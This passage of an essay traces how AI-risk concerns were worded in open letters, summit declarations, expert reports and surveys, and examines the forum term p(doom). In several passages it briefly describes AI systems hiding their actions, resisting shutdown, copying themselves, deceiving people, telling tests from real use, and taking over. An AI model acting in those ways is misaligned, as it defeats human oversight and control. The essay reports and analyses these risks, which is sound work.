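The disagreement existed within the group that produced the documents. Selman, who contributed to both the letter and the paper, told Popular Science that AI taking over was "not that big of a worry for us" and that "a few people" could study it. He said the letter was partly an attempt to calm the press. Tegmark wrote that truly thinking machines would be the most important event in history and could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humankind. He also reported that most of the AI researchers at the conference put the odds of human-level AI within their lifetimes above 50 percent. Both men could honestly support research on "robust and beneficial" AI, and the letter did not reveal that they differed.

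Etzioni and Russell had both signed the letter, but their disagreement became public in 2016, when Etzioni published an article denying that experts saw superintelligence as a threat to humanity. Russell co-wrote the reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, in *MIT Technology Review*.

Despite the organisers' caution, critics called the research agenda "anti-AI", which Russell and colleagues said they "vigorously contest". By the end of the year, Russell and Tegmark had also replied to a Washington think tank in *Think Tank Dismisses Leading AI Researchers as Luddites* (2015), describing their position as "not Luddism, but common sense".

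The letter's mild wording may not have been needed to attract signatures. The letter eventually collected more than 11,000, but the same institute's blunter letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, drew more than 30,000.

The 2015 letter had broad support. LeCun signed it but refused to sign the pause letter. Comparing the two is difficult, though, because the industry had changed along with the wording. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who attended the Puerto Rico meeting and helped draft the pause letter, remembered the mood in 2015 as collegial. "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another," he says in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* (2023). By 2023, a researcher at one of those companies might have declined to sign for reasons unrelated to the text.

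### The Asilomar principles of 2017

The institute returned to Asilomar in January 2017 with more than 100 researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers, and the meeting produced 23 principles for AI. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90 percent of attendees supported. *The New York Times* (2018) named Bostrom, Etzioni, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind among those present, in an article about a "feud over killer robots" between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

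Despite that high bar, the principles go beyond "robust and beneficial" and include the words "superintelligence" and "existential", both absent from the 2015 letter. The drafters made these words acceptable by adding conditions. Under one principle, catastrophic and existential risks must receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Both Bostrom and people who think the expected impact is close to zero can agree to that. Another principle, which opens with "There being no consensus", is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI.

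This handles disagreement better than leaving the subject out, because readers learn that people disagree, though not how much. About 1,800 AI and robotics researchers and 3,900 other people signed the principles, fewer than signed the letter of 2015. I wouldn't attribute the lower number to the word "existential", because an objection to any of the 23 principles could have kept someone from signing.

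### Bletchley, 2023

In November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a common declaration there.

A week earlier, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said in a speech that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. The summit's programme included a session on "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI", frontier AI being the most capable general-purpose systems. In the declaration, this became "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). "Issues" is much broader than "loss", because an issue of control could be anything from a bug to a machine that nobody can switch off.

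The declaration also refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but not to extinction or existential risk. The UK Government's official text (2023) begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities". The government's press release summarising it put intentional misuse ahead of problems of control and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns. Silicon UK's headline referred to a declaration of "AI's Danger", which is stronger than the text but much closer to it than the BBC's headline was to the letter in 2015.

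The vague wording allowed the British to get both Washington and Beijing to endorse the same text. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers signed a more specific statement, which mentioned systems able to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The Australian Government's page on *The Seoul Declaration* (2024) lists 27 countries and the European Union as signatories. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign. This is weak evidence that China didn't sign because of the wording, since its government may have had other reasons.

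### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese scientists have signed statements with far stronger wording. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are small meetings of mostly Western and Chinese researchers. The first took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The conveners included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

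At the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The *Financial Times* put the red lines in its headline. In Venice that September, the group warned that "loss of human control or malicious use" of advanced systems could be catastrophic for all of humanity.

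Scientists can agree on stronger wording than diplomats partly because a professor who signs a statement doesn't commit a government to anything. The choice of whom to invite also removed much of the disagreement in advance, since people who travel to a dialogue on AI safety tend to think there is a problem. The 2009 panel and the 2015 conference had to accommodate some people who did not. The dialogues show that researchers from rival countries can agree on strong wording, but they are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general would sign.

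### "Loss of control" becomes a standard term

The governments at Bletchley also backed a scientific review of AI risks, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio chaired it, and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. The report's advisory panel included nominees from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

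Here "loss of control" is a category of risk, and the experts distinguished two forms of it. In the active form, a system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, perhaps because the system's decisions are too complicated to check or because competitors who trust their machines move faster.

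Passive loss of control is the clearest example of what the term includes and "extinction" does not. Suppose banks, ministries and armies gradually hand their decisions to AI systems until nobody understands enough to take them back. Everybody might still be alive, and some might be content, but they would have lost control. In the five-step argument for AI catastrophe, loss of control comes at the fourth step and extinction is one possible result of the fifth. A scientist can therefore worry about loss of control without believing it will lead to extinction, which makes the phrase useful in a document with 96 contributors. Engineers can also partly test for it, for example by checking whether a system accepts correction.

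The disadvantage is that two people can use the same phrase for very different fears, so the report spells them out. It records that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the consequences would be so severe. Those consequences range up to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. This much detail would not fit in an open letter, and little of it reached the headlines. *The Guardian*'s guide to the report led with jobs, the climate and cyberwar.

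The second edition, written by more than 100 experts, came out in February 2026. The experts still disagreed about how likely loss of control was. They judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause it but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. They also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which is the worry behind Bostrom's treacherous turn.

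The phrase was associated with the fears of film audiences in 2009, became a study topic in 2014, and was on the programme of a government summit by 2023. By 2025 it was a standard term, at least among this fairly small group of experts. Bengio signed the 2015 letter, helped convene the dialogues and chaired the report, and Russell contributed to several of these texts. The group's shared vocabulary partly reflects its members' years of meeting one another.

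## P(doom), a forum abbreviation that became a public number

The researchers who met in Puerto Rico and Venice had to agree on a text. People with the same worries who argued online didn't have to agree on anything, and they developed a very different vocabulary.

In the 1990s much of the arguing took place on the Extropians mailing list, where both Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote. Around 2000 Yudkowsky started another list, SL4, short for "shock level 4", the top of his scale for how strange a future somebody could contemplate calmly. LessWrong followed in 2009. Its members wrote posts of several thousand words and shortened the terms they used most. "Existential risk" became "x-risk", and a sudden intelligence explosion became "foom", a sound effect. In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether to expect such an explosion, and their debate later became a book. "Notkilleveryoneism"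 appeared on Twitter around 2022, among people who wanted a name for preventing extinction that companies couldn't also apply to lesser problems, such as chatbots swearing.

"P(doom)" is easier for outsiders than terms they have to look up. P(A) is the standard notation for the probability of an event A, so anyone who remembers some school mathematics can understand "P(doom)", or at least believe they do.

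### From a sceptic's comment to the headlines

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a LessWrong comment of 25 May 2009 by the programmer Tim Tyler, who was mocking the idea. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that some of them wanted attention. He was writing about predictions of doom in general, not AI in particular, and his examples included the Doomsday Clock, Al Gore and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*. "Doom sells," Tyler wrote. He used the term again in 2010 to accuse Yudkowsky's institute of frightening people for donations, and other users downvoted the comment.

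Tyler may not be the source of the present usage, since the AI researcher Rohin Shah could have invented the term again independently. A LessWrong user who searched for it found no uses between 2010 and late 2021, when Shah used it in a written discussion with people from Yudkowsky's institute.

The term P(doom) spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, began to warn the public. Early that year the blog post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed well-known people's estimates, from 2 percent for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90 percent for Yudkowsky. In July Australia's ABC News called the term a "dark in-joke", and *Fast Company* explained to readers how to calculate their own score. In December Kevin Roose wrote about it in *The New York Times* under the headline "Silicon Valley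 Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". The following year the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records.

General news outlets took up p(doom) in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. CBS News put the figure in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), and the news site Axios published Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an explainer for people who had never heard of p(doom).

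### One belief, several numbers

In a January 2024 LessWrong post, *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King complained that nobody could tell what the term referred to. It might mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), or soon after someone builds superintelligence.

The outcome people mean by "doom" varies as much as the date. *Taboo P(doom)*, another forum post, describes two imaginary people with the same number. One expects AI to take humans apart for their atoms, and the other expects a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and everybody may live very well. People with nearly the same forecast can also give very different numbers, as a commenter on King's post showed with an invented couple, Alice and Bob. Both think humanity will very probably lose its power to AI, and neither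 is particularly worried that AI will kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of power as doom and gives 90 percent, while Bob counts only the killing and gives 5 percent. Their real disagreement is over whether AI is worth the loss of power, which Bob thinks it is.

Journalists also mix estimates of different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes Hinton's 10 to 20 percent estimate for extinction, then a 25 percent estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things will go "really, really badly".

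The time spans attached to p(doom) range from a few years to millennia. Cappelen and colleagues estimate it over a few thousand years. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent for the next three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). Even small changes of wording can alter the time span. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the 10 percent for "this decade", which ends around 2030, but the article itself uses "within the next decade", which runs to 2036.

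The condition is the easiest part to miss. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 50 percent chance that anybody ever builds AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if somebody does. Leaving other AI dangers aside, her overall probability is

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent if advanced AI is built, and at 20 percent overall, can truthfully give either number as her p(doom). If she also thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that anyone builds such AI in the next ten years, her figure for those ten years is at most 4 percent, even though her views are the same. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a commenter thought quite a few people reason in a similar way. They expect that current language models will not lead to AGI, but that AGI will probably be hard to align once it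 exists, so they may give a high p(doom) for the years before 2100 and a low one for those before 2030.

Two people can also reach 20 percent for different reasons. One thinks powerful AI is unlikely (25 percent) but would probably be disastrous (80 percent), while the other thinks it is likely (80 percent) but would probably not be disastrous (a 25 percent chance that it would).

Bengio did a calculation like Maria's in 2023. He put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at 50 percent and the chance that the AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity at somewhat more than 50 percent, and arrived at an overall risk of around 20 percent. Hinton puts the risk above 50 percent based on his own reading of the arguments, but lowers his estimate to between 10 and 20 percent because other people he respects are less worried.

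### Christiano's breakdown

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, gave some numbers on a podcast in 2023 that some listeners misinterpreted. In April he published a list of probabilities to clear up the confusion, and added the last figure in the table when a reader questioned him.

| Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| Humans build AI systems that take over | 15% |
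| AI takes over, whether humans or earlier AI systems built it | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years | 46% |
| Humans build AI systems that take over, if nobody tries to prevent it | about 50% |

Christiano used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. His estimates overlap, and a reader charted them in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*. The 20 percent for deaths consists of 11 points for deaths from an AI takeover and 9 for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive wars. The 46 percent for a ruined future consists of those same 9 points, 22 for takeover, and 15 for other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia. He therefore thought that people might well survive a takeover, and that humanity could lose its future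 without one.

Any of these numbers could be called his p(doom). The early-2023 blog list put it at 10 to 20 percent. Six days after he published the breakdown, *The Independent* ran the headline "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'".

Christiano asked readers to treat his figures as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 33 percent one day and 66 another. His breakdown is still useful because it shows where he disagrees with others. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of 12 percent in 2025, about a quarter of Christiano's 46. But Buterin also put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9 percent or more, which is at least three quarters of his total, while futures in which most people die make up less than half of Christiano's.

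### What researchers answer, and how the question changes it

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, defines the outcome in its general question, which asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people in the 2023 survey gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A minority of very high answers raised the mean, so a journalist can cite either the median or a figure about three times as high.

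Some respondents received a version limited to the next 100 years. Their mean was a little lower, at 14.4 percent, and their median was the same. Others estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 percent. That higher median is inconsistent with the others, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could destroy humanity and can't be likelier than all of them combined. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

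AI Impacts also asks researchers a question that mentions extinction. Manifold, a betting site, reproduces it on the page *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*. Respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point and divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

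The fourth survey, from December 2024, came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian business site, gives a median of 10 percent on the general question, double the 2023 figure, and a mean of 18.3 percent. The doubling overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and the median can jump from 5 to 10 when fairly few of them change their minds. The mean rose by only about two points. Across the three versions of the question combined, the mean was 18.2 percent, and 26 percent of respondents put the risk at 25 percent or more.

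Wording had a far bigger effect on forecast dates. Researchers asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50 percent chance by 2042. The equivalent date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. The survey team could not fully explain a 56-year gap between two such similar events. Anyone who gives a p(doom) "by 2050" has to rely on a forecast of this kind.

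Critics have attacked the surveys, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the charge that only a handful of people had answered the extinction questions, saying that at least 95 percent of respondents in 2023 answered each of the two types of extinction question. The more serious weakness is who responds. Only about a tenth of the nearly 20,000 addresses invited in 2024 led to a response, and the survey team thinks researchers at the leading companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it found people to invite.

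Who is asked can affect the answer more than how the question is worded. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members answered a slightly altered version of the general question, and their mean answer was 50.5 percent. People who go to such an event are likely to be worried already.

Ten percent has become something like the standard answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes how researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Because the models learned from human writing, their agreement is weak evidence about the risk and better evidence of what people have been writing.

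### Should people stop using it?

Besides finding the term ambiguous, King thought explicit probabilities put people off. Both the probabilities and the idea that AI might kill everyone seem odd to most people, so combining them gives listeners an easy excuse to dismiss both. He also pointed out that campaigners had warned the world about nuclear war and climate change while leaving most of the probabilities to academics. He would simply tell a general audience, "It's risky."

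King also complained that p(doom) had become a sign of group membership. People worried about AI were delighted when somebody powerful used the term, and some gave a high number to show which side they were on or to start a conversation. This makes people less honest about their estimates, and it lets opponents treat everyone who uses the term as one group of "doomers" and dismiss them all when one argues badly. King called his post "complete speculation", and his evidence was mostly his own arguments on Twitter, but some outsiders react as he feared. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* introduces p(doom) as a "pseudo-scientific" way to express the strength of a belief.

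One commenter replied to King that believing AI might well kill everyone sets a person apart far more than any abbreviation does, and is much easier to mock. That seems right, and if so, dropping the term would achieve less than King hoped.

The best defence of P(doom) comes from people who use the number to start a discussion. Liron Shapira asks guests for theirs on his show *Doom Debates*, and says that more than a third of them don't accept that the risk is between 10 and 90 percent. He admits that the answer may carry only one bit of information, whether a guest falls inside that range. Still, he found a debate between Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball much clearer once Tegmark had given more than 90 percent and Ball less than 0.1 percent. Without the numbers, both could have said they took the risk seriously.

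Yudkowsky also objects to the term. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong discussion, someone replied that anybody trying to prevent an AI takeover should have a rough idea of how likely one is, but disliked "doom" for covering too many events. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* defends the term, provided people define it carefully, and points out a difficulty that other forecasts don't have. People usually pin down someone's probability by asking what bet they would accept, but nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end.

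Defenders also say, correctly, that "I'm worried about AI" is at least as vague as "my p(doom) is 50 percent". But people can tell that the first statement is vague, while they are more likely to take a percentage for a precise claim and compare it with somebody else's.

Cappelen and colleagues break p(doom) into smaller estimates. They describe four things that could save humanity: science stalls, governments ban dangerous research, powerful systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people reliably catch and disable the harmful ones. The reader estimates how likely each is to work if the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each a 50 percent chance gets a p(doom) of about 6 percent, and would have to raise all four above 68 percent to get it below 1 percent. As with Carlsmith's six premises, a critic can then dispute one estimate at a time.

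### How 10 percent sounds inside and outside

Forecasters use probabilities to express how strongly they believe something. When they know little about an event, they avoid numbers close to 0 or 100, so "10 percent" can mean roughly "I doubt it, but I can't rule it out". Hinton used the number this way in September 2026, when he told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. In the same answer he said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

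Most people see such percentages on drug leaflets or in accident statistics, where they are based on counted cases. They also assume that anyone who found a 10 percent chance of disaster would stop. Axios compares the situation to a head of safety at Boeing announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company doesn't yet know how to make it safe. If anything, the comparison is too mild, since people can refuse to board a plane.

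No one has measured the 10 percent, but outsiders are not wrong to be alarmed by it, because a person who is unsure whether the risk is 1 percent or 30 has no reason to act as if it were 1. Not all insiders are calm about the number either. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and considers that absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with people from the AI companies.

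Christiano published a list of probabilities in 2023, but in September 2026, the week he joined OpenAI's board, he described the risk in words. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Readers can tell which outcome he fears and roughly when, but not whether "meaningful" is closer to 5 percent or to 50.

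## The 22-word extinction statement of 2023 and other open letters

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a statement that is a single sentence long. The signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they place this task "alongside" other dangers to whole societies, with pandemics and nuclear war as their examples. Unlike Christiano's warning, the statement gives an outcome but no date. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

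The statement came out after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 and before its October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words | 30 words |
| Danger | Propaganda, job loss, replacement by "nonhuman minds", loss of control | Extinction | None in the statement; a list in the introduction ends with extinction |
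| Demand | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | A "global priority" | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it |
| Who must act | AI companies or, failing them, governments | Not stated | Not stated |
| Well-known signatories | Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell, three company heads | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry |

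The signature counts are hard to compare. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which anyone could sign, has 31,810 signatures. The Center for AI Safety launched its statement with more than 350 signatories, most of whom it had approached, and confirmed them by email or in person. In the summer of 2026, the website of Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* showed 71,390 signatures, while the institute's list of letters showed 134,015.

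### The pause letter

The pause letter is the longest of the three texts and the least explicit about the worst outcome. The word "extinction" does not appear in its body. The letter instead asks whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, and whether we should automate all the jobs, develop minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. Both people who cared only about propaganda and people who expected a takeover could sign it.

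The demand was much more specific. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included all the key companies, and a government moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. They also wanted outside audits, liability for harm, ways to mark AI-generated content, and public money for safety research.

People could question each detail of the letter. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained how to tell whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4" (by the amount of computation used to train it) and why rivals would not catch up in six months. The institute also admitted that some signatories had hedged and that pranksters had added people who never signed. Bengio and Russell had advised on the text, but most signatories first saw it when the institute asked for their names. The 600-word letter had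 not produced full agreement either. "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent," the institute wrote.

### Why the second text was so short

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told *The New York Times* that he wanted the statement to unite experts who agreed that powerful AI was dangerous but disagreed about the specific dangers or the remedies. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) quotes him as saying that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

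Hendrycks also wanted to show how many people were worried. He described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private, and said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers". The Center for AI Safety introduced the statement as a way to create "common knowledge", which means that people share a worry, know that others share it, and know that the others know this too. Without common knowledge, researchers who share a worry may each keep quiet because they think they are alone.

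David Krueger, the machine learning professor who initiated the statement, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been taboo for most of his career and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, posted on an online forum, expressed the hope of moving the risk "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme.

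For this purpose the list of names mattered more than the sentence. An argument such as Carlsmith's would have given anyone who rejected one of its six premises a reason not to sign.

### The sentence, phrase by phrase

To mitigate a risk is to reduce it, by any amount and by any method. A company can do that while it keeps building AI, but it can't continue the same work under a "pause" or a "prohibition". "Mitigating" also presupposes that there is a risk to reduce, so anyone who doubts this has to reject the whole sentence.

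"Extinction" is the most exact word of the 22, but it doesn't cover the ruined futures that Christiano thought more likely than mass death. "From AI" is vaguer. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, took it to imply a machine acting on its own, and asked about people who use AI recklessly or maliciously. They thought a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same harm much sooner.

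Making something a "global priority" could mean spending a billion dollars on it or a trillion. Lazar and colleagues thought the term should be reserved for the most important and urgent problems, and they doubted that extinction from AI was one. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who signed the statement, explains in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he meant something much more modest. He thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI as it does on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar".

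The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is the hardest part to interpret. "Alongside" may mean that AI is equally dangerous, that it belongs to the same class of dangers, or only that it deserves a place on the list. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks mainly compared the effort required, recalling that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and calling for "the same level of effort" on AI. But its headline compares the size of the dangers, describing the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

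The comparison also softens the opening. Most pandemics and many nuclear wars would leave survivors, so a reader who focuses on the second half of the sentence may picture something well short of extinction. Days after signing, Schneier wrote that he didn't think AI threatened humanity with extinction, and that he had focused on the comparison when he should have paid attention to that word. He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

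The statement gives no mechanism, probability, date or remedy, so people who would have disagreed about all four could sign it. Scott Aaronson, who put the probability at 2 percent, signed it, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put it above 90 percent. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman also signed, although the panel they chaired in 2009 had been sceptical about loss of control. They may have changed their minds, or the wording may have been loose enough for them to sign without doing so.

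Yudkowsky told Fast Company, in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*, that the statement was "a tent large enough to include me". He said it "sounds true" both to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control and to someone who expects AI to kill everyone by default.

### Publicity and regulatory capture

The statement got the attention its organisers wanted. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared it and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. Five months later, he hosted the Bletchley summit.

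Some readers were impressed by the signatories but still wanted the missing argument. *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers of an AI newsletter, expressed respect for the scientists who had signed, but its author could not see how AI would cause extinction. Roose also noted that researchers sometimes "stop short of explaining how that would happen".

Others suspected the company heads' motives. An executive who warns that his product could end humanity is also telling investors that it is extremely powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy, and Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* suggested it might be hype.

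A more specific charge was regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules it wants, often ones that keep smaller competitors out. Sam Altman of OpenAI had just asked the US Senate for regulation and supported a government licence for makers of the largest models. Lazar and colleagues thought the proposals from industry leaders would "further cement their power", and distrusted people who wanted to profit from a dangerous technology and also be trusted to control the danger.

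These charges don't fit most of the other signatories. The list includes climate scientists, philosophers and a former president of Estonia, and Hinton had quit Google that month to speak more freely. The statement doesn't mention licences, so the charge of capture applies more to Altman's policy proposals. If Hendrycks is right that executives had been saying the same in private, where it could not help their marketing, publicity can't be the whole explanation. His account is hard to check, though, and he was not neutral.

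Lazar and colleagues had a better objection, which applies even if everyone was sincere. If the company heads believed that today's systems or the next ones might kill everybody, they should have shut down their data centres. If they thought the danger was further off, harms that AI already causes should come first. But a distant danger may need early preparation, as Hendrycks argued in the press release, noting that few people had thought about pandemics before Covid-19. He also insisted that societies should deal with present harms. Some signatories, including the roboticist Scott Niekum, gave those harms equal weight. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), Niekum discussed AI's effects on minorities and then long-term catastrophe.

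The objection is hardest to answer in the case of the executives. They might have replied that stopping alone would only give a competitor the lead. The Future of Life Institute suspected that many of them would privately welcome a pause, but the sentence they signed did not require them to try one.

### What Americans thought of it

The research organisation Rethink Priorities tested the sentence on the public within days. On 2 and 3 June 2023 it surveyed 2,503 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and kept the 2,407 who passed its attention checks. Because people on such sites are not typical Americans, the researchers modelled how answers varied with age, income, party and other traits, then used census data to estimate how all American adults would have answered.

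An estimated 59 percent agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. When the question was about support instead of agreement, 58 percent were in favour and 22 percent against. Young adults were the most likely to disagree, but most of them still agreed.

An estimated 68 percent of these people worried about AI "only a little bit" or less in daily life, about the same as in April, before the statement. The researchers also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1 percent, the median was 15 percent and the mean was 26 percent. In their April survey, which offered verbal answers instead of percentages, about two thirds had called extinction "not at all likely". Since worry had hardly changed, most of the difference between the two sets of extinction answers probably comes from the way the question was asked.

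People could therefore agree with the experts' sentence without being as alarmed as the experts. The researchers cautioned that people who agreed might not support any particular policy. Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they see, which may have added a few percentage points to the 59 percent.

For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 new respondents and asked them to explain their answers. It then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, counting some explanations under more than one.

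| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| People will stay in control | 9% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI has benefits | 9% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
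| AI isn't capable of it | 5% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| It is science fiction | 3% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |

The most common complaint was about the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which is the closest the statement comes to an argument. Many people took "alongside" to mean "as bad as" and disagreed. Some accepted that AI posed other risks, so they may have shared part of the concern while rejecting the ranking. Schneier, however, had signed because of the comparison.

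Other respondents brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention. One wrote that the earth was "literally" on fire. Younger respondents cited other priorities more often than older ones (43 percent versus 28 percent), but Rethink Priorities treated this as a pattern that a larger study would need to confirm.

People also filled in the missing date and mechanism for themselves. Those who said "not yet" were judging the AI they knew, and one mentioned that Siri couldn't even take down text messages properly. The sentence is about future systems, but the only clue is the word "risk". Others answered that a computer does what its programmers tell it, or that somebody could just switch it off. Bostrom and Russell discuss these objections at length, but someone who reads only the 22 words wouldn't learn from them that answers exist.

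A longer statement might not have persuaded the people who rejected this one. Their explanations were brief, the sample was not weighted to match the population, and people often invent reasons for an opinion after forming it. Rethink Priorities also didn't analyse the explanations of those who agreed. Many of them had only repeated that AI was risky, so they may not have understood the statement any better than those who rejected it.

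### A short text with a demand

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is almost as short as the 2023 sentence, but its signatories ask for a specific policy, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as "strong public buy-in". In the introduction, the institute borrowed the Center for AI Safety's phrase about creating "common knowledge" and applied it to opposition to a "rush to superintelligence".

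The introduction also lists reasons for concern, from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to national security and extinction. This helped attract a very different group of signatories. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The best-known names at the launch did not include Altman, Demis Hassabis or Dario Amodei, the three company heads who had signed the 2023 statement.

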